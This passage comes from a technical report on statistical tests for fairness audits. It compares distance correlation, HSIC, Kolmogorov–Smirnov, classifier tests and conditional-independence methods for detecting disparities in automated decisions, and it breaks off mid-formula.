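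Only one of the two variables has to be continuous, so the result applies to both yes/no decisions by age and scores by sex. It does not apply to tables with a few fixed categories, where the number of possible patterns is limited. Berrett and colleagues also proved that another permutation test can detect the pattern a given test misses, using a number of records proportional to 1/ρ². An auditor who can specify the pattern in advance can therefore choose a test that detects it.

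### The weight of each wave

Distance correlation loses most of its power when a disparity rises and falls just two or three times across an age range, because the weights in its formula are fixed. Such a pattern could matter in practice, unlike one with 50,000 turns.

Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2021) show in *BEAUTY Powered BEAST* that several well-known tests are approximately weighted sums over the same set of patterns. Chi-squared weights all patterns equally, while distance correlation uses unequal weights that do not adapt to the data. Distance correlation can lose considerable power when the dependence lies in patterns with low weights.

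For a score or an age spread evenly from 0 to 1, a short calculation gives the weights. Edelmann (2026), in *Approximating the Null Distribution of Generalized Distance Covariance*, states the general result that the weights are eigenvalues of the centred distance. A pattern f with an average of zero has weight λ if averaging it against the distances, with a minus sign, returns the same pattern multiplied by λ:

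λ f(x) = −∫ |x − y| f(y) dy + constant

As x passes y, the slope of |x − y| jumps from −1 to +1, a change of 2. Differentiating both sides twice therefore gives λf″ = −2f, whose solutions are waves. Because f averages to zero, the wave must be flat at both ends of the range, which leaves cos(πkx) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second derivative of cos(πkx) is −(πk)² cos(πkx), so

λ_k = 2 / (πk)²

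Edelmann and Goeman's formula uses sine waves instead of these cosines. The cosines are more convenient here because they are uncorrelated with one another when the values are evenly spread.

The first wave has 61% of the total weight. Edelmann uses such concentration to save computing time, since the few largest eigenvalues are often enough to determine a p-value, but it is a limitation for an auditor. The table compares the weights, as a percentage of the first wave's weight, with those of a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is a tenth of the range. The last column gives the power of distance correlation in the example of 1,000 decisions, calculated from large-sample theory.

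| k | Selection rate from youngest to oldest | Weight, distance covariance | Weight, Gaussian kernel | Power of distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 2 | Falls, rises | 25% | 87% | 26% |
| 3 | Falls, rises, falls | 11% | 69% | 9% |
| 10 | Changes direction nine times | 1% | 1% | 5% |

All four disparities are equally large, and a test designed for any one of them would have 80% power to detect it. The second row shows a system that treats middle-aged people differently from the young and the old. This is a realistic concern, and it is the kind of pattern auditors use distance correlation to find.

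The Gaussian weights are roughly proportional to exp(−(πkσ)²/2), where σ is the bandwidth as a fraction of the range. They stay fairly level over the first few waves and then fall sharply. At k = 20, the Gaussian weight is about 0.01% of the first wave's weight, compared with 0.25% for distance covariance. A common default sets the bandwidth to the median distance between records, which is 29% of the range here. At that bandwidth, the third wave's weight is only about 9% of the first's, so the default gives slow trends about as much extra weight as distance covariance does. The next section covers the choice of bandwidth.

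The loss is greater when the pattern is fine in both variables. Berrett and colleagues simulated records with the density

f(x, y) = 1 + sin(2πωx) sin(2πωy)

whose strength, by their measure, is 1/4 for every whole number ω. The squared distance covariance works out at 9/(16π⁴ω⁴), so doubling ω divides it by 16, and a test then needs roughly 16 times as many records. Their own test gives equal weight to all waves up to a limit M. In the simulations, its power was constant up to that limit and no better than the false-alarm rate beyond it. Raising M extended the range at the cost of some power against slower waves.

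### Two attributes together

Fine waves are not the only patterns with low weights. A disparity can also be confined to combinations of attributes, in which case it is often called intersectional. Suppose an employer's applicants divide equally into four groups by sex and age, with these selection rates:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Women | 45% | 55% | 50% |
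| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Younger women and older men are selected 10 percentage points less often than younger men and older women, but the decision is independent of sex and of age group when each is considered alone. Testing each attribute separately will therefore miss the disparity, however many records the auditor has.

Distance correlation can test the pair of attributes jointly, but it gives this pattern a low weight. With both attributes coded 0 and 1, two groups that differ on one attribute are a distance of 1 apart, and two that differ on both are √2 apart. The weights follow from the same calculation as for the waves, with an average over four groups in place of the integral. A main effect, such as a gap between men and women of all ages, has the value +1 for two groups and −1 for the other two. Starting from younger men, the group that shares their sex is 1 away with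 the value +1, the group that shares their age is 1 away with the value −1, and the remaining group is √2 away with the value −1:

weight of a main effect = −(1 − 1 − √2)/4 = √2/4 ≈ 0.354

In the interaction, the pattern in the table, both groups at distance 1 have the value −1 and the group at distance √2 has the value +1:

weight of the interaction = −(−1 − 1 + √2)/4 = (2 − √2)/4 ≈ 0.146

Distance correlation on the pair gives the interaction about 0.41 times the weight of a main effect. With 1,000 decisions, the test has about 81% power against a 10-point gap between men and women, but only about 45% against the interaction.

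| Test of the interaction | Decisions for 80% power |
|---|---|
| The two 55% groups against the two 45% groups | 780 |
| Chi-squared on the four groups | 1,090 |
| Distance correlation on the pair | 1,850 |

Chi-squared gives the interaction the same weight as each of the two main effects, and it needs more records than the direct comparison because it tests for all three. HSIC with same/different coding of the four groups is equivalent to chi-squared here because the groups are equally large. If the auditor used city-block distance, which adds up the differences on the two attributes, the groups that differ on both would be 2 apart instead of √2. The interaction would then have a weight of exactly zero, so the test would miss it with any amount of data.

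The imbalance grows as the auditor includes more attributes. With six yes/no attributes and 64 equal groups, the same calculation shows that an interaction between two attributes gets about 14% of the weight of a main effect, and an interaction among all six gets about 4%. A chi-squared test on the 64 groups weights all 63 patterns equally but spreads its sensitivity across them. It would need about 3,300 decisions to detect an interaction of the size in the table.

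In practice, intersectional groups are rarely equal in size, and the low weight of rare categories then adds to the problem.

### Local gaps and gaps that cancel

A system can also treat two groups alike except near the cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the cut-off is 50. The system raises everyone in the first group who would have scored between 48 and 50 to just above the cut-off, and lowers everyone in the second group who would have scored between 50 and 52 to just below it. The selection rate becomes 52% for the first group and 48% for the second.

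Comparing the decisions detects this 4-point gap with 80% power from about 4,900 people. Distance correlation applied to the scores of the same people has only about 6% power. For two groups, the squared distance covariance is proportional to

∫ [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]² dt

where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of each group that score below t. In this example the two shares differ only for t between 48 and 52. If the score distributions instead differed gradually over the whole range, with the same 4-point gap at the cut-off, the integral would be 40 times as large and the power almost 90%. Scores are more informative than decisions when a disparity is broad, but an auditor who receives the scores should still test the decisions as well.

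Heller, Heller and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables*, using tests that divide the scores into intervals and compare the number of people from each group in each interval. When two distributions differed by one narrow peak, three intervals worked best. When they differed by many narrow peaks, 34 intervals gave 88% power, and three intervals gave 58% less. Because the best number depends on a pattern that the auditor does not know, they proposed trying every number of intervals and using the smallest p-value, corrected for the search. This method had 79% power against the many peaks and 83% against the single peak, compared with 89% for three intervals against the single peak.

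A gap confined to one small subgroup is hard to detect in a test of the whole file. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants apply through one branch, which accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, while the other branches accept 50% of both. If each branch has as many men as women, the overall gap is 1 percentage point, and an audit of the whole file needs about 78,500 decisions to detect it with 80% power. A test within the branch needs only 196 decisions, or a file of about 3,900. If the auditor tests 20 such branches with a Bonferroni correction, a file of about 7,500 decisions is still enough.

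The diluted gap disappears completely from the combined file when another branch of the same size has the opposite gap. The rates then follow the same pattern as in the table for sex and age, with branch in place of age. Decisions in the combined file are independent of sex, so a pass is the correct result for a test of that independence. The auditor can find the two gaps only by including branch in the analysis.

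### Text embeddings and other long outputs

To test an AI system that produces text or images instead of a decision or score, an auditor can convert each output into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. Distance correlation and HSIC work on embeddings, but the longer the embedding, the fewer kinds of dependence they can detect.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, analysed the case where both variables are long lists and the number of records is comparatively small. If the numbers within each list are not too strongly related, the distances between all pairs of records are almost the same. Over such a narrow range, the distance is close to a straight-line function of its own square, and

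|x − x′|² = |x|² + |x′|² − 2x·x′

Double centring removes the first two terms and leaves the product x·x′, which is the linear kernel. The squared distance covariance is then approximately

dCov²(X, Y) ≈ (1/τ) Σ_i Σ_j Cov²(X_i, Y_j)

where τ is a constant and X_i and Y_j are single components of the two lists. The test detects only linear dependence between single components, which is the limitation that distance correlation was invented to overcome. The same holds for HSIC with common kernels, because a smooth kernel is also nearly a straight line over a narrow range of distances.

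In most audits, the output is a long list of numbers, but the protected attribute is a single number or category. For this case, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2023) show in *Statistical Insights into HSIC in High Dimensions* that when the list is longer than the number of records, HSIC detects only differences in the average output. It misses differences in spread, such as when a chatbot's reference letters are the same on average for women and men but vary more for women. Detecting a dependence that appears only in the squares of the list's components requires the number of records to grow faster than the length of the list.

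The simulations used 100 records and a single numerical variable as the attribute. The table shows the power of distance correlation at the 5% significance level.

| Length of the list | Attribute depends on the components | Attribute depends on their squares | Attribute changes only the correlations between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 97% | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 65% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 18% | 4% |

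HSIC with a Gaussian kernel did slightly worse in the middle case, with power falling from 93% to 13%. In the last column, both tests rejected about as often as they would have under independence.

Zhang and colleagues simulated normally distributed data, not embeddings. In their theory, the loss is smaller when the components are strongly related, because the list then behaves like a shorter one. Real embeddings may have such components, so the figures are a warning rather than an estimate for any particular audit. A different kernel is unlikely to help much. *Generalized Kernel Distance Covariance in High Dimensions* (Han and Shen, 2021) proves, mainly for normal data, that a wide range of kernels and bandwidths give the same power when both lists are long. Other proposals are to use different distances, as in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019),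 or to add up separate tests of each component. Zhang and colleagues object that separate tests miss dependence that appears only in combinations of components.

### The case for favouring broad disparities

No test can have power against every kind of dependence, so giving most weight to broad patterns may be sensible. Berrett (2022), in *Discussion of 'Multiscale Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'*, calls the preference for slow waves "a methodological choice" and notes that statisticians could design a test for any other frequencies. The most common approaches assume that the important departures from independence are smooth and fairly strong. In an audit, a selection rate that falls steadily with age disadvantages all older applicants, whereas a rate that goes up and down with every month of age disadvantages no recognisable group, and it is hard to see why a system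 would produce it.

This defence is convincing for very fine waves but much weaker for the other cases. The interaction between sex and age affects four large groups, and it has low weight because of how distance is measured, not because the pattern is fine-grained. Sharp local differences are also common in automated decisions, because cut-offs create them and some models, such as decision trees, split people at exact thresholds.

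Developers can also change which patterns of dependence remain. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted rankings until their own measure, which detects only monotone dependence, showed full fairness. Distance correlation and HSIC stayed above zero. The researchers attribute this to non-monotone dependence, though chance also keeps the basic sample versions of both statistics above zero. Some dependence could likewise remain after training with a distance covariance penalty, which Huang and Liu use. This penalizes the patterns with the highest weights most, so any remaining dependence is likely to be in patterns with low weights. An audit that uses the same statistic would have little power to detect it.

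## Choosing a kernel or a narrower test

An auditor who suspects a particular pattern can give it more weight by changing the bandwidth of the HSIC kernel or by switching to a targeted test, which is designed to detect one kind of departure from independence. Either change reduces power against other patterns. The choice matters for scores, ages, several groups and long outputs such as text embeddings, but not for two groups and a yes/no decision, where distance correlation, HSIC and a comparison of selection rates are equivalent.

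### What the bandwidth changes

A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth smooths over large parts of the age range, which suits slow trends. With a narrow bandwidth, it compares each person only with people close in age, so it can detect fine patterns. But it then gives similar weight to so many possible patterns that their combined chance variation hides a single real one.

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no decisions, in which the selection rate follows a wave between about 56% and 44% across the age range. A test designed for a particular wave would have 80% power to detect it. The columns show HSIC's approximate power, calculated from large-sample theory, with the bandwidth given as a fraction of the age range.

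| Selection rate from youngest to oldest | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.29 (median rule) | All three, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 38% | 67% | 78% | At least 64% |
| Falls, rises | 37% | 62% | 45% | At least 45% |
| Falls, rises, falls | 37% | 52% | 9% | At least 34% |
| Changes direction nine times | 31% | 5% | 5% | At least 17% |

*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) calls the default median rule a reasonable first guess for many types of data. The rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between records, which depends on how spread out the records are, but a disparity may vary on a much smaller scale. In the paper's extreme example, two variables share only their fifteenth decimal place. A test based on ordinary distances would need an impractically large number of records to detect the link, while a test that extracted that digit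 would find it immediately.

Irrelevant columns also weaken HSIC with the default median rule. Xu and colleagues simulated two dependent variables and added columns of pure noise. With 4 dimensions, the test detected the dependence reliably in a reasonably large sample, but it was less reliable with 10 or 15. An auditor who tests a decision against many attributes at once faces the same problem.

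Ties can make the median rule unusable. If a fraud-detection system gives 75% of people a score of zero, 56% of all pairs have identical scores, so the median distance is zero and the kernel is undefined. Kim and colleagues avoid this by taking the median of only the positive distances. Another version of the rule divides the median by √2. An audit report should therefore state the bandwidth used, since "HSIC with the median rule" can describe several tests.

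### Combining bandwidths

An auditor can run the test with several bandwidths and use the smallest p-value, corrected for the number of bandwidths tried. The last column of the table applies a Bonferroni correction to the three bandwidths. Each figure is the power of the best single bandwidth at a significance level of 0.05/3, so the combined test has at least that much power. Compared with the median rule, the combined test may lose up to 14 percentage points of power against a steady decline, but its power against the third pattern rises from 9% to at least 34%.

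The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because tests with neighbouring bandwidths tend to give similar results. To recover some power, the auditor can take the smallest p-value and apply the permutation method described earlier for several categories.

The same approach works for two different tests. An auditor who receives both scores and decisions could test each at a level of 0.025. A comparison of selection rates that had 80% power on its own would then have 71%.

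### Kernels learned from data

Xu and colleagues learn the kernel from part of the data. The auditor splits the records in two and uses one part to train a neural network that converts records into new features, chosen to give HSIC the highest estimated power. That power depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the HSIC estimate divided by its standard deviation. The auditor then fixes the kernel and runs a permutation test on the other part. The false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level because the auditor did not use the test records to choose the kernel.

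They also describe a simpler test in which the network learns a score f(x, y) for each pair of values, and the statistic is the average score over the m test records. At the 5% level, its power is approximately

Φ( [√m (T₁ − T₀) − 1.645 τ₀] / τ₁ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z, T₁ is the expected score for true pairs and T₀ for shuffled pairs, and τ₁ and τ₀ are the corresponding standard deviations. A large average difference between true and shuffled pairs is not enough for high power if the scores also vary widely.

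In the simulation with noise columns, the learned kernel needed far fewer records than the median rule to detect the dependence. On difficult problems, learned HSIC tests also generally outperformed learned tests based on mutual information.

Data used to train a kernel can't also be used for the test. If an auditor split the 1,000 decisions of the running example in half, power against the 5-point gap would fall from 35% to 20%, and the training would gain nothing because the choice of kernel doesn't matter for two binary variables. For the waves, a kernel that had learned the pattern perfectly from 500 decisions would have about 51% power on the other 500. That would be much better than before for the fastest wave but worse for the steady decline, and a network is unlikely to learn much from 500 records with such a weak pattern.

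Learning the kernel is more attractive when the auditor has older decisions from the same system, because training on them doesn't reduce the test sample. If the system has changed since then, the test remains valid, but the kernel may suit a pattern that no longer exists. The auditor should also fix any split between training and test data in advance, because different random splits can give different results.

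### Narrower tests for scores

For scores and two groups, the simplest targeted test compares the average scores. The Mann–Whitney test, a rank test, compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, it needs about 2,100 people for 80% power, while the test of averages needs about 2,000. The rank test is less sensitive to extreme scores and gives the same result if the company rescales its scores without changing their order.

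Both tests miss some serious disparities. In the earlier example, everyone in one group scores 60 and the other group splits evenly between 30 and 90, so the averages are equal and each group has the higher score in half of the comparisons.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed for such cases. Its statistic is the largest difference, across all possible values, between the shares of the two groups that score below a value. This is the largest disparity in selection rates that any single cut-off could produce. In the example it is 50 percentage points. An auditor can therefore compare the statistic directly with a tolerance for disparities, which isn't possible with a distance correlation or an HSIC value.

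The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also better than distance correlation at finding some local gaps. In the earlier example of a system that moved people across its cut-off, distance correlation on the scores had about 6% power. With the same 4,900 people, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has at least 53% power, because the gap at the cut-off alone exceeds the critical value that often. Comparing the decisions directly has 80% power, so it is the better choice when the cut-off is known. Kolmogorov–Smirnov is more useful when a vendor's customers each set their own cut-offs.

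### A classifier that guesses the group

In the classifier two-sample test, a second model guesses people's group from the system's output. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) measures that model's success by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score for belonging to that group than it gives a randomly chosen member of the other group, with ties counted as one half. If output and group are independent, AUC is 0.5 for every classifier. In the running example, a gap of 5 percentage points between two selection rates gives an AUC of 0.525.

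Earlier versions of the test used accuracy, which is misleading when groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants belong to the majority, a classifier that assigns everyone to it is 90% accurate but cannot tell the groups apart. AUC does not have this problem. Mougan and colleagues test whether AUC exceeds 0.5 with the Brunner–Munzel test, a relative of the Mann–Whitney test that does not assume the two distributions have the same shape.

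In simulations, the version of the test based on AUC had higher power than the version based on accuracy, which discards information about how confident each guess was. The simulated data had two equally common groups and two correlated, normally distributed features. The distance between the groups' averages varied from almost zero to small, with 1,000 runs at each setting and logistic regression as the classifier. A large-sample calculation for normal scores suggests that the accuracy version needs about 1.5 times as many test records to reach the same power.

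When the output is a single score, however, logistic regression only rescales it and may reverse its order. The AUC test is then a rank test on the held-out records, and the auditor has used the training records to learn which group scores higher. A more flexible classifier could detect the group whose scores are split between 30 and 90, but Kolmogorov–Smirnov can do so without training. The classifier test is most useful for outputs with many numbers, such as embeddings, where distances between records carry little information about complex patterns.

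The test's power depends on which classifier it uses. Using US census data, Mougan and colleagues audited the same income model with seven types of classifier and got AUCs from 0.63 for a decision tree to 0.82 for logistic regression. A company that chose the weakest classifier would be more likely to pass the audit.

Those values come from a stricter test than demographic parity requires. The classifier inferred group membership from Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. Mougan and colleagues argue that equal treatment requires these contributions, not just the predictions, to be independent of group. Contributions can differ between groups and still add up to the same distribution of predictions. For predicted travel time, the classifier distinguished white people from people of mixed race with an AUC of 0.56 when it used contributions and 0.50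 when it used predictions. An auditor who wants to test only demographic parity should give the classifier the predictions alone.

### Age and other continuous attributes

Maximal correlation, the largest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce, does not favour slow trends. For a yes/no decision, the best transformation replaces each age with the selection rate at that age, so

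maximal correlation² = variance of the selection rate across ages / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the overall selection rate. In the wave example it is about 0.09 for every wave, however often the rate changes direction.

Estimating it is harder. If no two applicants have exactly the same age, a sufficiently flexible transformation of age can match every decision in the sample, so the sample value is 1 even when age and decisions are independent. Practical versions must limit the transformations, which again makes them more sensitive to some patterns than others.

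Kim and colleagues proposed a coefficient whose population value, for yes/no decisions, is the squared maximal correlation. It can be estimated without transformations, by sorting people by age and counting how often neighbours in that order received the same decision. Its power is almost equal across the first ten waves but very low. With 1,000 decisions it is about 8% for each wave, and reaching 80% would take about 100,000.

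Generalized demographic parity, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends the gap between two groups to continuous attributes. For a yes/no decision, it is the average absolute difference between the selection rate at each age and the overall rate. In the wave example it is 4 percentage points for every wave, which is easier to compare with a tolerance than a correlation of 0.09 is. But it has a similar bias in small samples. If an auditor divides the 1,000 applicants into ten equal age bands, chance alone produces an average difference of about 3.8 points, so the auditor needs a permutation test to judge whether an observed value is larger than chance would produce. For scores, the measure compares only averages, so it misses differences in spread.

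### Small intersectional groups

No choice of kernel can make up for the lack of records in small groups defined by several attributes, such as older women from one ethnic minority. The size-adaptive method of Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues uses the normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones.

Suppose a system selects 50% of applicants overall but only 2 of the 10 in one such group. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval for the group's selection rate of −5% to 45%, which includes impossible values. With a uniform prior, which treats all selection rates as equally likely beforehand, the 95% Bayesian interval is 6% to 52%, so the group could have a disadvantage as large as 44 percentage points or a slight advantage.

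In a group this small, the prior strongly affects the result. If an employer hires 2% of all applicants and nobody from a group of 10, a uniform prior gives that group an estimated hiring rate of 8%, four times the overall rate. A prior centred on the overall rate would be more sensible, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the group's results.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Three recent simulation studies compare distance correlation and HSIC with other tests, and their rankings differ because the studies simulated different patterns. Kim and colleagues studied a numerical variable and a categorical one, which in an audit could be a score and an ethnic group. They divided the numerical range into equal blocks and made one category more common in each. With six categories and a weak signal, the favoured category made up 37.5% of its block and each of the others 12.5%. In a second,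 "wiggly" design, the favoured category changed 39 times across 40 narrow blocks.

The table shows power at the 5% level over 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. HSIC used the median rule for the numerical variable. In the wiggly row, the numerical variable determined the category exactly.

| Setting | Records | Neighbour-based coefficient | Distance covariance | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 categories, weak signal | 200 | 55% | 92% | 91% |
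| 10 categories, weak signal | 300 | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| 30 categories, weak signal | 300 | 99% | 89% | 85% |
| 6 categories, wiggly, strongest signal | 200 | 100% | 28% | 13% |

In the first row, a standard comparison of averages (analysis of variance) had 76% power. Distance covariance and HSIC were the strongest tests when the pattern was broad, but they mostly missed a perfect relationship when it alternated quickly. Kim and colleagues attribute these misses to distances and a bandwidth that are too coarse for the pattern. A score is unlikely to alternate between ethnic groups 40 times, so the first two rows are more relevant to most audits. However, the signals in those rows are still far stronger than a gap of a few percentage points.

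Karch, Perez-Alonso and Bergsma (2024), in *Beyond Pearson’s Correlation*, examined how much power psychologists might lose by using a general test instead of ordinary correlation. They simulated 360 combinations of sample size (10 to 150 people), type of relationship, strength of relationship and error distribution, drawing 10,000 samples for each combination. The relationships included straight lines, inverted U shapes and cycles.

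| Test | Largest loss of power compared with Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 7 points |
| Heller–Heller–Gorfine (HHG) combined with Pearson | 11 points |
| HHG alone | 34 points |
| HSIC with the median rule | 42 points |

HHG uses the distances between records to form many two-by-two tables and adds up their test statistics. It performed poorly on linear relationships, so Karch and colleagues combined it with Pearson correlation by doubling the smaller of the two p-values. This reduced the largest loss of power from 34 points to 11. Distance correlation lost less than that and had 24 points more power than Pearson on average. Karch and colleagues recommend distance correlation when the type of relationship is unknown.

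HSIC's 42-point loss was its worst across many settings, and it does not contradict the strong results in Kim and colleagues' block design. In real data on how well 80 people aged 4 to 25 distinguished between emotions, scores fell until adolescence and then rose. The p-value was 0.024 for HSIC, 0.041 for distance correlation and 0.115 for Pearson correlation. Still, a default that can lose 42 points is risky for an auditor who has no particular pattern in mind.

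Neural networks can also learn a test from simulations, without using any of the audit data. In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) trained networks to distinguish independent samples from dependent ones. For each of four sample sizes, they generated 20,000 independent samples and 20,000 dependent ones, in 20 patterns ranging from straight lines to spirals. Their best network took as input an image of the scatterplot and 19 standard statistics, including distance correlation and HSIC. They set its cut-off using another 50,000 independent samples of each size.

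With 100 records, this network had an average power of 86% across the 20 patterns, compared with 82% for the best version of HHG and 80% for mutual information. It also had the highest overall power on six patterns that were not in its training data. But Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations tended to do better on straight lines, so targeted tests are still useful when the pattern is simple and known in advance.

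These networks accept only two continuous variables, so they cannot test yes/no decisions, sex or race, and auditors cannot yet use them for most of their work. The method could be useful in audits if someone trained a network on realistic disparities, such as age thresholds and gaps near a cut-off.

### Matching the test to the audit

These tests check whether the output depends on the attribute at all. An auditor who also wants to allow for legitimate factors needs a conditional version.

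| Situation | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decision, two groups | Difference in selection rates | Equivalent to distance correlation and HSIC, and gives the gap in percentage points |
| Yes/no decision, several groups of unequal size | Chi-squared, and each small group against everyone else | HSIC gives small groups very little weight |
| Decision or score, age in years | Distance correlation, and any age limit set by law | Loses little power for steady trends and can detect some others |
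| Same, with a suspected rise and fall | HSIC with a bandwidth of about a tenth of the range | Higher power than distance correlation for patterns with a few turns |
| Score, two groups, known cut-off | Selection rates at the cut-off, and distance correlation on the scores | Covers both local and broad disparities |
| Score, two groups, cut-offs that vary between users | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Finds the largest gap at any cut-off |
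| Embeddings or other long outputs | Classifier with AUC, or a learned kernel | Fixed distances miss many complex patterns |
| Very small intersectional group | Bayesian interval | Shows how large the disparity could be |

The auditor must choose the test and any kernel before seeing the data. Reporting only the smallest p-value from several tests raises the false-alarm rate, as it does when testing several attributes. A company that wants to pass has an incentive to choose a test that is less likely to detect dependence. If its selection rate falls steadily with age, as in the first row of the bandwidth table, using a bandwidth of 0.02 instead of the median rule raises its chance of passing from 22% to 62%. The audit plan should therefore specify the statistic, the coding of the attribute, the rule for setting the bandwidth, the random seed and any correction for multiple tests.

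An auditor may notice an unexpected pattern after running the planned test. Karch and colleagues recommend treating significant results from additional tests as exploratory and confirming them on separate data. In an audit, this means requesting a new file of decisions and specifying the test before the file arrives.

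## Testing for dependence after allowing for legitimate factors

A company whose system fails a test of demographic parity may reply that the groups differ in qualifications, credit risk or something else that should affect the decision. To check this, the auditor has to compare people who are alike on those legitimate factors. The null hypothesis becomes conditional independence, meaning that the protected attribute gives no information about the output among people with the same values of those factors.

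### Conditional demographic parity and equalized odds

Conditional demographic parity is demographic parity within each level of the legitimate factors. For a yes/no decision Ŷ, an attribute S with two values and factors L, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, L = l)

for every value l that occurs in both groups. Equalized odds has the same form, with the actual outcome in place of L. A lender satisfies it by accepting equal shares of each group among people who would repay, and equal shares among people who would default. A lender usually sees repayment only for the people it accepted, so an auditor often can't check equalized odds on all applicants. Conditional demographic parity needs only facts known at the time of the decision.

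Suppose the 1,000 decisions of the running example come from an employer, and the auditor now learns who has a degree.

| | First group | Favourable | Second group | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 250 | 150 (60%) | 125 | 75 (60%) |
| No degree | 250 | 100 (40%) | 375 | 150 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |

The 5-point gap vanishes once the auditor compares people with the same education. The reverse can also happen. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women:

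| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At every income level, women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to be approved, but in this example women have higher incomes, so the overall approval rates are equal. A test of demographic parity would pass this lender in about 95% of audits, no matter how many records the auditor had.

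When the factors have only a few levels, the auditor can shuffle decisions within each level and combine the results. Detecting the lender's 20-point gaps with 80% power then takes about 290 applicants, half of them women, compared with about 190 for a 20-point gap between two equal groups with no factors to allow for. The auditor needs more applicants because the comparison uses only the variation in sex within each income level. If the factors account for a share R² of the variation in the attribute (36% in this example), the auditor needs about 1/(1 − R²) times as many records.

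### Disputes over the list of factors

Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice of legitimate factors to the auditor, and that choice can decide the result. If the list omits a real qualification, the auditor may blame the employer for a difference that the qualification explains. If it includes a factor that itself reflects discrimination, such as previous salary, the auditor may excuse a disparity that should be reported. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, African Americans have more prior offences on average than Caucasians. An auditor will want to condition on prior offences if they think the records reflect only behaviour, but may not if they think the records partly reflect heavier policing.

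A longer list of legitimate factors makes a system more likely to pass. In the extreme case, the company persuades the auditor to include the system's own risk score. If the system accepts everyone above a cut-off, people with the same score always receive the same decision, so the system is certain to pass. Including proxies for the protected attribute has a weaker effect of the same kind, and also reduces the test's power. Suppose the 5-point gap in the running example remained at every level of the factors. Power would fall from 35% to about 20% if the factors accounted for half the variation in group membership, and to about 8% if they accounted for 90%. The auditor should therefore fix the list before seeing the decisions, and report the unconditional gap next to the conditional one.

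### Factors with many values

Five factors with four levels each have 1,024 combinations. If 1,000 people were assigned to these at random, with each combination equally likely, about three-quarters of the combinations would contain at most one person, leaving no one to compare. Wider bands put more people in each combination, but those people differ more on the factor itself. Suppose a system uses only income, and its approval rate rises steadily from 40% at the bottom of an income band to 60% at the top. If one group's average position is 40% of the way up the band and the other's is 60%, their approval rates within the band are 48% and 52%. The audit would find a 4-point gap that comes entirely from income.

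*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) compares its kernel conditional test, KCI, with an older test that groups similar records and shuffles within the groups. The older test almost always missed real dependence when there were more than about three conditioning variables (the legitimate factors in an audit). KCI removes the parts of the attribute and the output that these factors can predict, then tests the residuals for dependence.

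Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a simpler test that also uses residuals. They predict the attribute and the output separately from the factors, with any regression method. They then multiply each person's two prediction errors, average the products and divide by the standard error. If people from one group tend to score below what their qualifications predict, the average moves away from zero. Some regression audits of insurers, which the next section covers, use a similar idea. The kernel test extends Shah and Peters's test to many transformations of the attribute and the output, so it can also detect nonlinear dependence between the residuals.

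Partial distance correlation takes a shortcut by working only with distance correlations between pairs of variables. For a ranking R, protected attributes Z and task features X, it is

pdCor(R, Z | X) = (dCor_RZ − dCor_RX × dCor_ZX) / √[(1 − dCor²_RX)(1 − dCor²_ZX)]

where dCor_RZ is the distance correlation between R and Z, and likewise for the others. Ordinary partial correlation has the same formula, but here a value of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence. Kontemeniotis and colleagues simulated two unrelated variables and added the same third variable to both, so that the two were independent given the third. This resembles an audit in which education is related to both the attribute and the ranking. With 1,000 records, the permutation test at the 5% level rejected in 36% to 49% of samples for 12 of the 15 pairs of distributions. With 10,000 records it rejected in 56% to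 65%, because more data only made the wrong target clearer. In another simulation, where the variables were dependent given the third, the test had almost no power with up to 500 records. An auditor should not use it to find either violations or passes.

### How CONDOR works

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) present CONDOR (conditional distance correlation for rankings) in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*. The method needs a table of task features X, protected attributes Z and ranking positions R, but no access to the system that produced the ranking.

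The auditor first computes a table of similarities between every pair of people for each of X, Z and R. For numerical variables, a Gaussian kernel measures the similarity. For categorical variables, the similarity falls exponentially with the number of attributes on which two people differ.

The next step removes what the task features explain. With K_X as the table of similarities on the task features, the auditor computes

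M = I − K_X (K_X + nεI)⁻¹

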